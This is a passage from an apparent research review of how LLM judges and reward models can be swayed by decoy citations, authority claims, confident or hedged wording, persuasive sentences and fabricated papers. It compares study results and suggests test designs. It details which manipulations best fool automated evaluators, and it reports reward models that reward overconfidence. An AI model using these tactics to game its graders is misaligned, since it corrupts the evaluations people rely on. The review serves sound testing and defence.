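| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | No clear change |

With references added, Llama, GPT and Claude made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, the opposite of what simple deference to references would produce. An invented reference lowered the error rate on false claims by 13.9 points for Llama and 6.5 for Claude. The simplest explanation is that a reference made these three models more suspicious of the claim it accompanied, whether true or false. An attacker who added a decoy citation to a false claim would have made these models less likely to accept it.

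Suspicion doesn't explain the results for the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, which made more errors on both true and false claims. Khurana and colleagues suggest that these models treat a citation as an endorsement. That fits the rise of up to 4.6 points in error rates on false claims, but it should also have made the models more accurate on true claims, and they became less accurate. Perhaps the extra text made the claims harder to assess.

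Real references did almost as much harm as invented ones in some models. They raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. In GPT 5.4 mini, the increase was 15.6 points, compared with 19.6 for invented references, so most of the effect in that model came from having a reference at all. However, the real references mostly didn't support the claims. By design, half of all the pairings joined a claim in one field to a reference from another, and the "real" references for general knowledge were all mismatched. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of a good reference.

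Another reason for caution is that the grader, the small model Qwen3-8B, couldn't look up sources. Two researchers also checked 1,500 responses by hand and reported 90.7% agreement, but this seems to be agreement with each other, not with the grader.

Some of the errors on true claims may not be errors. If a prompt says that a nonexistent article reports some true fact, the statement about the article is false, and a model can reasonably object to it. A grader that looks only at the fact may still mark the model wrong. This would inflate the error rate on true claims with invented references, where the paper finds its largest effects. The paper also describes this as the worst condition for every model, but that can't be right for Gemma 3 4B, which got 42.2% of false claims wrong without any reference and only 24.1% of true claims wrong with an invented one.

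### Reasoning models as judges

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, resist appeals to authority. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller R1-70b, with three ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1 is in the same family as DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, and R1-70b is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to reason like R1, so comparing the models within each pair gives some idea of what reasoning adds.

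In two kinds of task, the researchers added statements that cited an authority in support of a wrong answer. In one, the judge chose between two answers from a preference dataset. In the other, it had to pick the correct option out of ten in an exam question, which is closer to answering questions than to judging answers. The researchers ran each test three times and averaged the results.

Adding an expert citation seemed to do no harm on preference pairs. Average accuracy over the five judges changed by between −1 and +8 points, depending on the dataset. The 8-point gain probably comes from an unusually low starting figure. On that dataset, the judges averaged 66% without the citation and 74% with it, but in the paper's three other experiments they averaged 73%, 69% and 75% without any manipulation. The researchers instead suggest that an expert citation may prompt the judge to check more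 thoroughly.

Accuracy on exam questions dropped much further. The table gives each judge's percentage of correct choices without and with the authority statement.

| Judge | Maths | Chemistry | History | Psychology | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 → 43 | 53 → 38 | 74 → 75 | 80 → 78 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 94 → 91 | 91 → 78 | 69 → 52 | 82 → 70 | 11.3 |
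| Llama 3.3 70B | 41 → 29 | 40 → 20 | 69 → 52 | 76 → 70 | 13.8 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 57 → 38 | 40 → 38 | 61 → 29 | 71 → 45 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 → 33 | 51 → 20 | 67 → 49 | 78 → 66 | 22.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are generally more robust on factual questions, but their figures for authority statements are mixed. DeepSeek-R1 lost about half as much accuracy as DeepSeek-V3, but R1-70b lost more than Llama 3.3, and GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, lost the least.

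Single figures in the table aren't very reliable. DeepSeek-R1's chemistry score fell from 91% to 78%, but it scored only 76% on unaltered chemistry questions in another of the paper's experiments. The averages are more convincing. In maths, chemistry and history, the five judges' average score was lower with an authority statement than on any of the paper's four sets of unaltered questions.

The paper doesn't report a consistency rate, which matters for interpreting one of its results. GPT-4o kept only 40% of its chemistry choices after the researchers added an authority statement. It kept a similar share, 37% to 42%, when they added an irrelevant sentence, which had little effect on its accuracy, so most of those changes were probably noise.

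An authority statement is also more direct than a decoy citation. In an example the paper gives for a later experiment, a named professor at a famous university states which option is correct. A model might ignore decoy citations but still follow a statement like this.

### Why the results differ

*Justice or Prejudice?* suggests that bias has more effect when two answers are close in quality, since a small influence can then change the winner. Its consistency rates fit this idea, with judges keeping at least 97% of their verdicts on a set of factual questions where the researchers had made one answer clearly better, compared with 86% to 93% on the preference pairs. But the authority test used only preference pairs, so the study didn't check whether a wide gap in quality protects a judge from fake references. A wide gap may not be enough, since adding emotional language to answers in the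 factual set changed between 20% and 35% of verdicts.

The results from Wang and colleagues seem to point the other way, because authority did more damage on factual questions than on preferences. The two findings are compatible if judges are easier to sway when they are less certain. A ten-option chemistry question has one correct answer, but a judge that doesn't know it may be as easy to sway as one comparing two equally good essays. Four of the five judges lost the most accuracy in the subject where they had been least accurate to begin with, or tied for least accurate. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly changed in maths, where it was right 94% of the time. The exception, R1-70b, was weakest in chemistry but lost only two points there. Wang and colleagues also read some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found that it abandoned a correct chemistry answer after an authority undermined its confidence.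 This explanation has the most support, though nobody has tested it by varying a judge's certainty while holding everything else fixed.

Relevance seems to matter less than one might expect. In FalseCite, matching the source to the claim's topic made it slightly less harmful to GPT-4o mini and clearly less harmful to the two smaller models. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, references chosen to suit GPT-4's answers were almost exactly as harmful as references chosen by broad subject, although the two sets also differed in placement and style. The largest effect of relevance was on legal claims in AuthorityBench, where DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7.0% of claims when the reference was also legal and on 35.7% when it came from another field. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no sensitivity to the match in any field. All of these comparisons concern the topic of a reference. None of them tests whether a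 judge can distinguish a source that supports the claim from one that is only about the same subject, as a good judge should.

The choice of judge makes a difference. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, the gap ranged from 1 to 24 points across judges given the same pairs and references. Neither size nor general ability predicts the result well. In AuthorityBench, both Gemma models made more errors on false claims with an invented reference, although one has about eight times as many parameters as the other. Khurana and colleagues take this as a trait of the model family. But the judge can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o kept 78.7% of its verdicts in *Justice or Prejudice?* and between 86% and 97% in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used the same temperature and preference pairs from four of the same five sources. GPT-4o's consistency rate in the earlier study was 92.5%, close to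 the range Wang and colleagues found, so the authority statements may have had no effect on GPT-4o in their experiment.

Format might explain some of this. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, web addresses affected all six judges least, perhaps because they are short and familiar. But the difference is often tiny. For GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, web addresses and books differ by about two pairs out of 150, and only GLM-4 and ChatGPT show a difference of more than ten.

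AuthorityBench tested format more thoroughly, with 40 templates in seven groups, but it didn't include web links. Changing the format moved a model's error rate by 4 to 17 points. Naming the source before the claim was the most or second most harmful format in five of the seven models. Giving only an author and a year was the least harmful in six. FalseCite's stock phrases also put the source first, which may be one reason its effects were so large. Footnotes had no consistent effect. They lowered errors in Gemma 3 4B but raised them in Phi-4 Mini.

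The prestige of the source made no consistent difference. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 journals and other venues into four tiers, and a made-up article in an obscure journal had about as much effect as one in a famous journal. The region suggested by an author's surname didn't matter either, and the publication date mattered very little. An attacker would gain nothing by inventing a more distinguished source, at least with these models. A modest set of fake references from ordinary journals is probably enough for testing, and testers' effort is better spent varying where the reference appears.

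The two 2024 studies also gave their judges different instructions, which may matter as much as any of these other differences. *Justice or Prejudice?* told judges to consider depth and level of detail, and a reference can look like both. Arena-Hard-Auto's standard instruction tells the judge to consider whether an answer is concise, and the version that *Style Outweighs Substance* used in its main experiments tells the judge to penalise unnecessary details. The paper doesn't make clear which version it used for the reference tests, but with either one, a judge that called a reference list unnecessary was following its instructions. Neither study tested this explanation. A tester could easily do so by running the same matched pairs with the line about concision and then without it, and checking whether the references go from hurting an answer to helping it.

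## Testing with certain and uncertain wording

In published tests, language-model judges have often penalized correct answers for uncertain wording but have rarely favored wrong answers because they sounded confident. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) provides the most detailed evidence, using a benchmark called EMBER. The five judges it tested are now old, and there seems to be no published rerun on judges from 2025 or 2026, so its figures are mainly of historical interest. Newer studies with different designs give a partial update.

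### How EMBER works

EMBER has two parts. The first contains 2,000 answers to trivia questions and web-search queries, half by GPT-4 and half by Newbing, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Human assessors marked 1,691 of the answers right and 309 wrong. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and the answer under test, and replies only "yes" or "no". Because the judge has the reference answer, it doesn't need to infer anything from the answer's tone.

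The second part contains 823 pairs of responses to instructions (832 according to an appendix). GPT-4o wrote both responses, one correct and one with a subtle error. Here the judge must pick the correct response without a reference. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

The cues come from *Relying on the Unreliable*, in which Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine language models multiple-choice questions and found 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners in their replies. EMBER uses the 20 most common of each and samples them by frequency, so the phrases models use most also appear most in the test. The EMBER researchers had to correct only about 2% of GPT-4o's edits to the answers and 4% of its edits to the pairs.

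Some of the weakeners do more than express doubt. In about 15% of cases, the author says they don't know or can't give a definitive answer. In another 7%, the author says that something seems unlikely, which could reverse the claim. A judge that rejects "I don't know, but the capital is Paris" may be treating it as a failure to answer, so part of EMBER's hedging penalty could come from these phrases.

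### One answer at a time

The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's 844 right answers and 156 wrong answers that each judge accepted. "Certain" answers include a strengthener, and "hedged" answers include a weakener.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, certain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, certain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
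| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

Strengtheners, or expressions of certainty, made four of the judges less likely to accept wrong answers and had no net effect on GPT-4-turbo. On Newbing's answers, they led two judges to accept more wrong answers, but by at most 1.3 percentage points, or two answers out of 153.

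Weakeners had much larger effects. Llama-3-8B went from accepting nearly all right answers to accepting fewer than half. Hedging made GPT-4o stricter but less accurate. Its acceptance rate fell by 19.0 points for right answers but only 6.5 points for wrong ones, and its accuracy over all 1,000 of GPT-4's answers fell from 91% to 76%. Noise can't explain the drop in accepted right answers, because 19.4% of them went from accepted to rejected and only 0.4% went the other way.

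The small loss from strengtheners is harder to interpret because EMBER has no neutral phrase as a control, so adding any phrase might have caused it. GPT-4o newly rejected about 18 right answers and newly accepted about 5 (p = 0.01 on McNemar's test). The comparison between strengtheners and weakeners is more reliable because both add a phrase.

The GPT-4-turbo row differs from the paper's main table, which shows this judge accepting more right answers when they hedge (88.5%, up from 86.5%). The paper is probably mistaken in describing GPT-4-turbo as an exception that prefers answers with cues. The appendix reports results for the trivia questions and the search queries separately, and combining them gives the main table's figures with the columns for right and wrong answers swapped. With the columns switched back, GPT-4-turbo shows the usual preferences, but weakly.

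Judges usually accepted right answers most often with plain wording, less often with certain wording and least often with hedged wording. This order held in nine of the ten combinations of judge and answer source, counting one tie between plain and certain wording. In the exception, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted Newbing's hedged answers slightly more often than its certain ones.

The paper also concludes that more capable judges are more robust. That is true of the two Llama models, but hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of right answers far more than Llama-3-70B's or GPT-4-turbo's. The effect also depended on which model wrote the answer. When GPT-4o judged Newbing's right answers, hedging lowered acceptance only from 88.9% to 82.3%. A single figure for a judge's sensitivity to hedging can therefore be misleading, even on one kind of task.

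### Two answers in competition

The pairs show more directly what an attacker could gain. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the right response.

| Judge | Both plain | Right plain, wrong certain | Right plain, wrong hedged | Right hedged, wrong plain | Right hedged, wrong certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 72.0 | 75.8 |
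| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 58.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 95.1 | 96.2 | 88.3 | 90.3 |

All five judges did worse when the right response hedged and the wrong one sounded certain. Llama-3-8B fell from 77.0% to 52.2%, barely better than chance, and GPT-4o fell from 93.3% to 90.3%. But every judge was less likely to choose the wrong response when it sounded certain than when it was worded plainly, whether the right response was plain or hedged.

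An attacker gains more by deleting the hedge from a wrong response than by replacing it with a strengthener. When a hedged wrong response competes with a plain right one, Llama-3-8B picks the wrong one 5.9% of the time. This rises to 23.0% if the attacker deletes the hedge and to 15.9% if they replace it with a strengthener. For GPT-4o, the three figures are 3.8%, 6.7% and 4.9%.

A plausible reason is that a plain statement already implies that its author is sure. Zhou and colleagues saw this in people. They showed 25 participants the opening words of an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time both when it sounded certain and when it made a plain statement. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. If judges read plain statements the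 same way, an extra assurance gives them almost no new information.

This limits the attack, because an attacker whose text expresses no doubt has nothing to remove, and models seldom express doubt unless a prompt encourages them to. The attacker gains most when rivals hedge, which the attacker usually can't control.

### The penalty for honest hedging

Judges' bias against uncertain wording mainly harms writers who admit real doubt. EMBER used Llama-3-70B to judge GPT-4o's responses against those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Both responses in a pair could be right, or neither. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons with plain wording, but only 22.8% after weakeners (phrases that express uncertainty) were added to its responses. The second result would rank GPT-3.5-turbo above GPT-4o on a leaderboard.

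In EMBER's pairs, the same judge still picked the right response 72.0% of the time when that response hedged and the wrong one was plain. The results may differ because each of those pairs contained a right and a wrong response. When two responses are about equally good, even a small bias against hedging can decide the winner. However, this was a test of one pair of models with one judge.

Human graders showed no such dislike. Nine people, in three groups of three, graded 100 of the question-answering items against the reference answers, with each group seeing one version. Their accuracy was 87.3% with plain wording, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with weakeners. A test this small could miss a penalty of a few points, but it would probably have detected one as large as GPT-4o's.

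Hedging can be a sign of error. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 53% of the models' answers worded with certainty were correct, compared with 32% of their hedged ones. But in EMBER's question-answering test, the judge had the reference answer, and hedging doesn't change whether an answer matches it.

How a good judge should treat hedging depends on its job. For a judge that checks facts, EMBER's standard is appropriate: the cue should change nothing. For a judge that rates quality or trains other models, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose a different standard:

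r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Here r is the score, C a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U an expression of uncertainty. A correct answer should score best when it is stated directly, but an incorrect one should score better with a hedge, because its author has at least warned the reader. An author who knows the judge ranks answers this way has a reason to hedge only when they think they are wrong.

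Simple changes to the prompt didn't reliably fix the problem. EMBER tested two of them separately on Llama-3-70B, warning it that the cues might be deceptive and asking it to reason step by step. On pairs where the right response hedged and the wrong one was plain, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 72.0% to 87.1%, while the warning raised it only to 74.1%.

The paper says that both methods improved robustness, but its question-answering figures show the reverse for correct answers written by GPT-4. Llama-3-70B originally lost 3.0 points on these answers when they were hedged. The loss grew to 4.3 points with the warning and 13.6 points with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning may give a judge more opportunity to find grounds for rejecting a hedged answer, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

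### Evidence from newer judges

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* reports the closest test on current judges. The test uses 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. A language model rewrote each wrong answer to sound definite and each right one to sound doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

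Opus could have lost at most one point to confidence cues in this test, unless the cues also helped it. The effect on the other two judges is unknown because the researchers didn't test them on the original answers. Gemma's 7.2% error rate could come mostly from the wording or mostly from the questions. Every item also combined both cues, so the test can't separate their effects.

The same study's test of authority was much harder for these judges. When the wrong answers included invented studies and scholarly language, accuracy was 78.8% for Opus, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma. The questions in both tests came from the same collection, so harder questions probably don't explain the extra errors. A tester with limited time should probably start with decoy citations for these three judges.

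*Faithful or Fabricated?* gives some evidence that an assertive tone can help a summary win a judge's verdict. Five small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two summaries with the same content, one of which the researchers had made more assertive. The share of verdicts favouring the assertive summary rose by 4 to 11 points, and by 8 to 14 points when the judges had instructions to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The paper suggests that the judges gave the assertive tone undeserved credit on criteria such as fluency.

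This doesn't necessarily contradict EMBER. Rewriting a summary in a firmer tone may remove hedges as well as add assurance, and a more assertive tone differs from a phrase expressing the author's certainty. These judges also had to choose the better summary overall, while EMBER's had to choose the correct response. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the smaller shifts could be noise.

### Reward models that prefer confidence

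A reward model is a judge whose scores guide another model's training, so its preference for confident answers can pass to that model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this preference in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better. They added a confidence rating to the end of each response, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3).

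When the two responses were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher number, even if the response was bad. When the worse of two responses had the higher number, the models picked it much more often than they did without the numbers.

Because this test compares high confidence with low confidence, it can't show whether reward models favour confident wording or penalise uncertain wording. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty for uncertainty matters more. The reward model they examined gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and strengtheners 0.82, which matches the first part of EMBER's order. They also found that the people whose preferences train such models were biased against uncertainty, but not in favour of strengtheners.

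Fein and colleagues found the same bias against hedged answers in 2026. They tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, on general knowledge, reasoning and maths questions. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, the opposite of the proposed ranking. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. Specialised reward models therefore still have this bias, even though Claude Opus 4.6 chose nearly all the hedged correct answers in a different test.

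A little algebra shows how such a reward teaches overconfidence. Suppose a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, a 2026 paper, writes the expected reward as

E(c, p) = p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c)

where f is the reward for a right answer and g is the reward for a wrong one. If the reward model gives more points for higher confidence in both cases, f and g both rise with c. E then rises with c whatever the value of p, so the model earns the most by always claiming to be certain. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on c, and the paper accordingly finds that it has no bias toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

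A reward can also favour overconfidence more subtly. The paper analyses one for which E is proportional to (pk + 1)·ln(ck + 1) − ck, where k is a positive constant. E is highest when the stated confidence c equals the true accuracy p, but overstating confidence reduces it less than understating confidence by the same amount. With k = 10 and a model that is right half the time, claiming 80% confidence loses about half as much reward as claiming 20%. A model that is unsure of its own accuracy therefore does better to err towards overstating its confidence.

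Leng and colleagues also tested the effect of training. The table gives the calibration error of Llama-3-8B when it answered without explaining its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.8 | 9.3 | 46.1 | 43.1 |
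| Ordinary prompts, ordinary reward model | 17.3 | 6.8 | 42.5 | 40.8 |
| Some prompts ask for confidence, ordinary reward model | 22.2 | 9.6 | 54.8 | 49.5 |
| Some prompts ask for confidence, corrected reward model | 12.1 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 38.5 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the reward model. With the ordinary reward model, calibration error was 7 to 15 points higher on all four tests. In the second row, though, training on ordinary prompts slightly reduced the error on these tests, while raising it on the other two in the study. Reinforcement learning didn't always make this model more overconfident, but it did so more consistently when the reward model could score stated confidence.

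To correct the reward model, Leng and colleagues trained it further on the same kind of altered pairs. They taught it to prefer high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. Their other method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the response before scoring and then adjusts the score:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, Δ is a running average of such scores, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is set to 2. High stated confidence raises the score of an above-average answer and lowers that of a below-average one. On CommonsenseQA, this method cut Llama-3-8B's calibration error to 4.6 points. Neither method needs an answer key, so both depend on how well the reward model can recognise a good answer without a confidence statement.

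Fein and colleagues instead tried to remove the bias from the reward model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. They compared this activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The average difference gave them a direction associated with hedging, and they subtracted the part of each answer's activity that lay along it. This reduced the bias in all five models. Afterwards, the models scored direct wording higher when they could already distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and hedged wording higher when they couldn't.

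*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that models often write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they hedge more. Training a reward model to penalize padding might therefore also teach it to penalize honest doubt, so it is worth repeating the test with hedged answers after any change meant to control length.

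## Testing with persuasive argument and repeated challenge

Besides adding a reference or a confident phrase, an author can appeal to the judge directly, imitate careful work throughout the submission, or dispute the verdict if the judge accepts replies. Published tests suggest that disputing the verdict influences the judge most. Persuasive sentences usually changed the scores of wrong maths solutions by a few percent, while challenges after the verdict reversed about half of two judges' decisions in one experiment. These studies used different judges and measures, so the comparison is rough.

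### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasion can raise a wrong maths solution's score. GPT-4o wrote faulty solutions to up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. Fourteen judges scored every solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence.

The table covers the four judges in the main results (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5). Each judge was tested on six benchmarks, which gives 24 cases per technique.

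| Technique | What the added sentence does | Cases where the score rose | Average change, four judges | Average change, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims the judge has approved similar work before | 22 | +3.2% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | Mentions the author's effort and asks for fairness in return | 23 | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Identity | Tells the judge that approval fits its role | 20 | +1.8% | About 0 |
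| Authority | Claims an expert checked the solution | 18 | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's insight | 16 | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| Majority | Claims most people agree | 11 | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity | Mentions the author's difficulties | 7 | −1.0% | −1.8% |

These averages are lower than the published ones because Hwang and colleagues averaged only the cases where the score rose. By that method, even pity appears to work, raising scores by 0.9%. Over all 24 cases, appeals to majority and pity lowered scores on average. Claims of expert approval also lowered scores with GPT-4o on five of the six benchmarks, and with GPT-4o mini on all six.

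The paper's headline figure of "up to 8%" comes from GPT-3.5 on one benchmark of 40 competition questions, where a claim of consistency raised the average score from 3.88 to 4.19. Some of the other ten judges showed larger rises. The largest was 53%, for LLaMA 3.2 1B on the same 40 questions when the solution claimed expert approval. That model's rises on the other benchmarks were 5.2% or less, so the 53% rise is probably a quirk of a very small model on a small set of questions.

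The clean scores are arguably more worrying than the increases. Without persuasive text, GPT-3.5 gave these wrong solutions an average of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them 2.6 to 3.3. Partial credit is fair, since the instruction also mentioned clarity and completeness. But the study doesn't set a pass mark, so its results can't show how many wrong solutions would pass because of persuasion. It also didn't test correct solutions or use a neutral sentence as a control.

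Larger models weren't reliably more resistant to persuasion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, claims of consistency raised scores by an average of 3.7% at 1 billion parameters, 8.5% at 3 billion, 7.9% at 7 billion, 2.4% at 14 billion and 4.0% at 72 billion. The reasoning model o4-mini gave slightly higher scores for all seven techniques on one benchmark, but scores up to 17.9% lower for six of them on another.

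Combining techniques had a larger effect. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, consistency and identity together raised scores by an average of 7.8%, about twice the sum of their separate effects. But this was the strongest of 21 possible pairs, and two added sentences also add more text than one.

The same judge compared pairs of solutions to 100 maths questions. Claims of consistency raised the persuasive side's share of wins from 36% to 42%. Nearly all of this gain came from ties, since the other side's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%.

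Warning the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques, including consistency, but not the effect of identity or reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because it often used the persuasive claims in its justification. Hwang and colleagues tested these instructions only on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge and one benchmark, where no technique raised scores by more than 1.8% without them. This is weak evidence that warnings fail, because a warning had very little effect to remove.

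### Imitating rigorous work

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used whole research papers as the persuasive text. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers without running any experiments and made up the results. Three models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged the models' scores.

The researchers set two pass marks using 200 real submissions to the conference ICLR 2025. A pass mark of 7 brought the panel's acceptance rate closest to the conference's rate of 31.7%. With a pass mark of 6.67, papers that passed had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by the human reviewers.

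| Strategy in the fabricated papers | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Adding detailed statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polishing the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hiding a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| Choosing favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
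| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Fabricated papers did about as well as real submissions under the weakest strategy and twice as well under the strongest. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to persuasion, because there were no fabricated papers without a strategy to compare against, and the most successful strategy changed the supposed findings as well as the style. A large improvement is a good reason to accept a paper if the improvement is real, but a reviewer with only the text can't check whether it is. The experiment therefore mostly shows that these judges accepted invented evidence, as other judges have accepted invented references.

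The reviewers sometimes noticed a problem and passed the paper anyway. Depending on the strategy, o3 raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of papers, then gave an accepting score to 26% to 52% of those. Under three conditions, o4-mini accepted every paper it flagged, but it flagged only 2% to 6% of them. A test that records only verdicts would miss this failure, which needs a different remedy from a failure to notice the problem.

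Jiang and colleagues also asked the reviewers to check for fabrication while reviewing 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ones. The share of papers that drew an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptance at the stricter mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been correct, since half the papers were real, but Jiang and colleagues don't report results for real and fabricated papers separately. With this instruction, only o3 of the three reviewers detected any of the fabricated papers. It flagged 82% of them, along with 45% of the real ones.

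Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Formalism Trap*, studied text that imitates verification or claims consensus without the work to support it. GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 22,500 reasoning records on general questions, software problems and long conversations. The prompts contained false leads, distracting text and invented conclusions attributed to peer models. A judge from a different model family then scored each record from 1 to 5 on how well its reasoning supported the answer.

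The paper's new measure, the Evaluative Dissonance Index, is

D = (E − 1)/4 − A

where E is the judge's score for the reasoning and A is 1 if the final answer counts as accurate and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers call the judge "captured" when D is above 0.5, which means that the reasoning got a 4 or 5 although the answer was wrong. This happened in about 8.7% of records.

The index has a serious flaw because the paper defines A in two ways. In one place, A is the judge's own verdict on the answer. A high D then means only that the judge praised the reasoning behind an answer it marked wrong, which can be reasonable if the only mistake is in the last line. A judge that gives a false answer 5 out of 5 and marks it correct gets D = 0, the same as a perfect judge. Elsewhere, A is the true accuracy of the answer, which makes the index more useful, but it still can't distinguish good reasoning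 with one mistake from reasoning that only looks sound.

The evidence on what causes capture is also weak. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the rhetoric in each record, and a statistical classifier used the labels to predict capture. Labels describing conformity with the group were among the strongest predictors. The classifier ranked a captured record above an uncaptured one about 88% of the time (chance is 50%), and about 75% of the time on a type of task it wasn't trained on. But Gemini's input included the judge's scores and the answer's accuracy, and one of the labels was "evaluator capture", so the classifier was partly predicting capture from labels that already reflected it.

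Shehata and Li compared the labels with a count of formatting marks, such as lists and brackets, and found a correlation of 0.16, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. This correlation does not measure whether formatting misleads judges. At its strictest setting, their proposed filter for captured judges catches only about 3% of cases, and 91% of its alarms are correct. At the default setting, it catches 71% of cases, and 29% of its alarms are correct.

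The paper's hypothesis may still be right. A tester could check it with matched pairs of the same wrong answer. One copy would include a false claim that the answer had been checked or that others agreed with it, and the control copy would include neutral text of the same length and format instead.

### A true answer against a forceful false one

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) staged one-round debates on questions from TruthfulQA. One model explained the correct answer neutrally, and another argued for a false answer forcefully and without admitting doubt. A judge then picked which answer was correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. They tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with the same model playing all three roles in each debate.

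The persuasion override rate (POR) is the share of debates in which the judge picks the false answer. The confidence-weighted version gives more weight to verdicts the judge was sure of:

CW-POR = (sum of c over wrong verdicts) / (sum of c over all verdicts)

The confidence c is the judge's rating divided by 5, multiplied by the probability the model assigns to the more likely of the two possible verdicts. The two verdicts' probabilities are first scaled to add up to 1. In the paper's example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

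The other numbers in this example are invented.

| Debate | Verdict | Rating / 5 | Probability | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Right | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.720 |
| 3 | Right | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.420 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.736 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.240 |

The judge is wrong in two of five debates, so POR is 40%. CW-POR is 0.976/3.066, or 32%, which is lower because the judge is less confident when it is wrong.

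CW-POR equals POR multiplied by the judge's average confidence when wrong and divided by its average confidence overall, so it measures relative confidence. A judge that is certain of every verdict gets the same score as one that is equally unsure of every verdict if they make the same number of mistakes. A tester who wants to know how confident a judge is in its errors should also report its average confidence on wrong verdicts.

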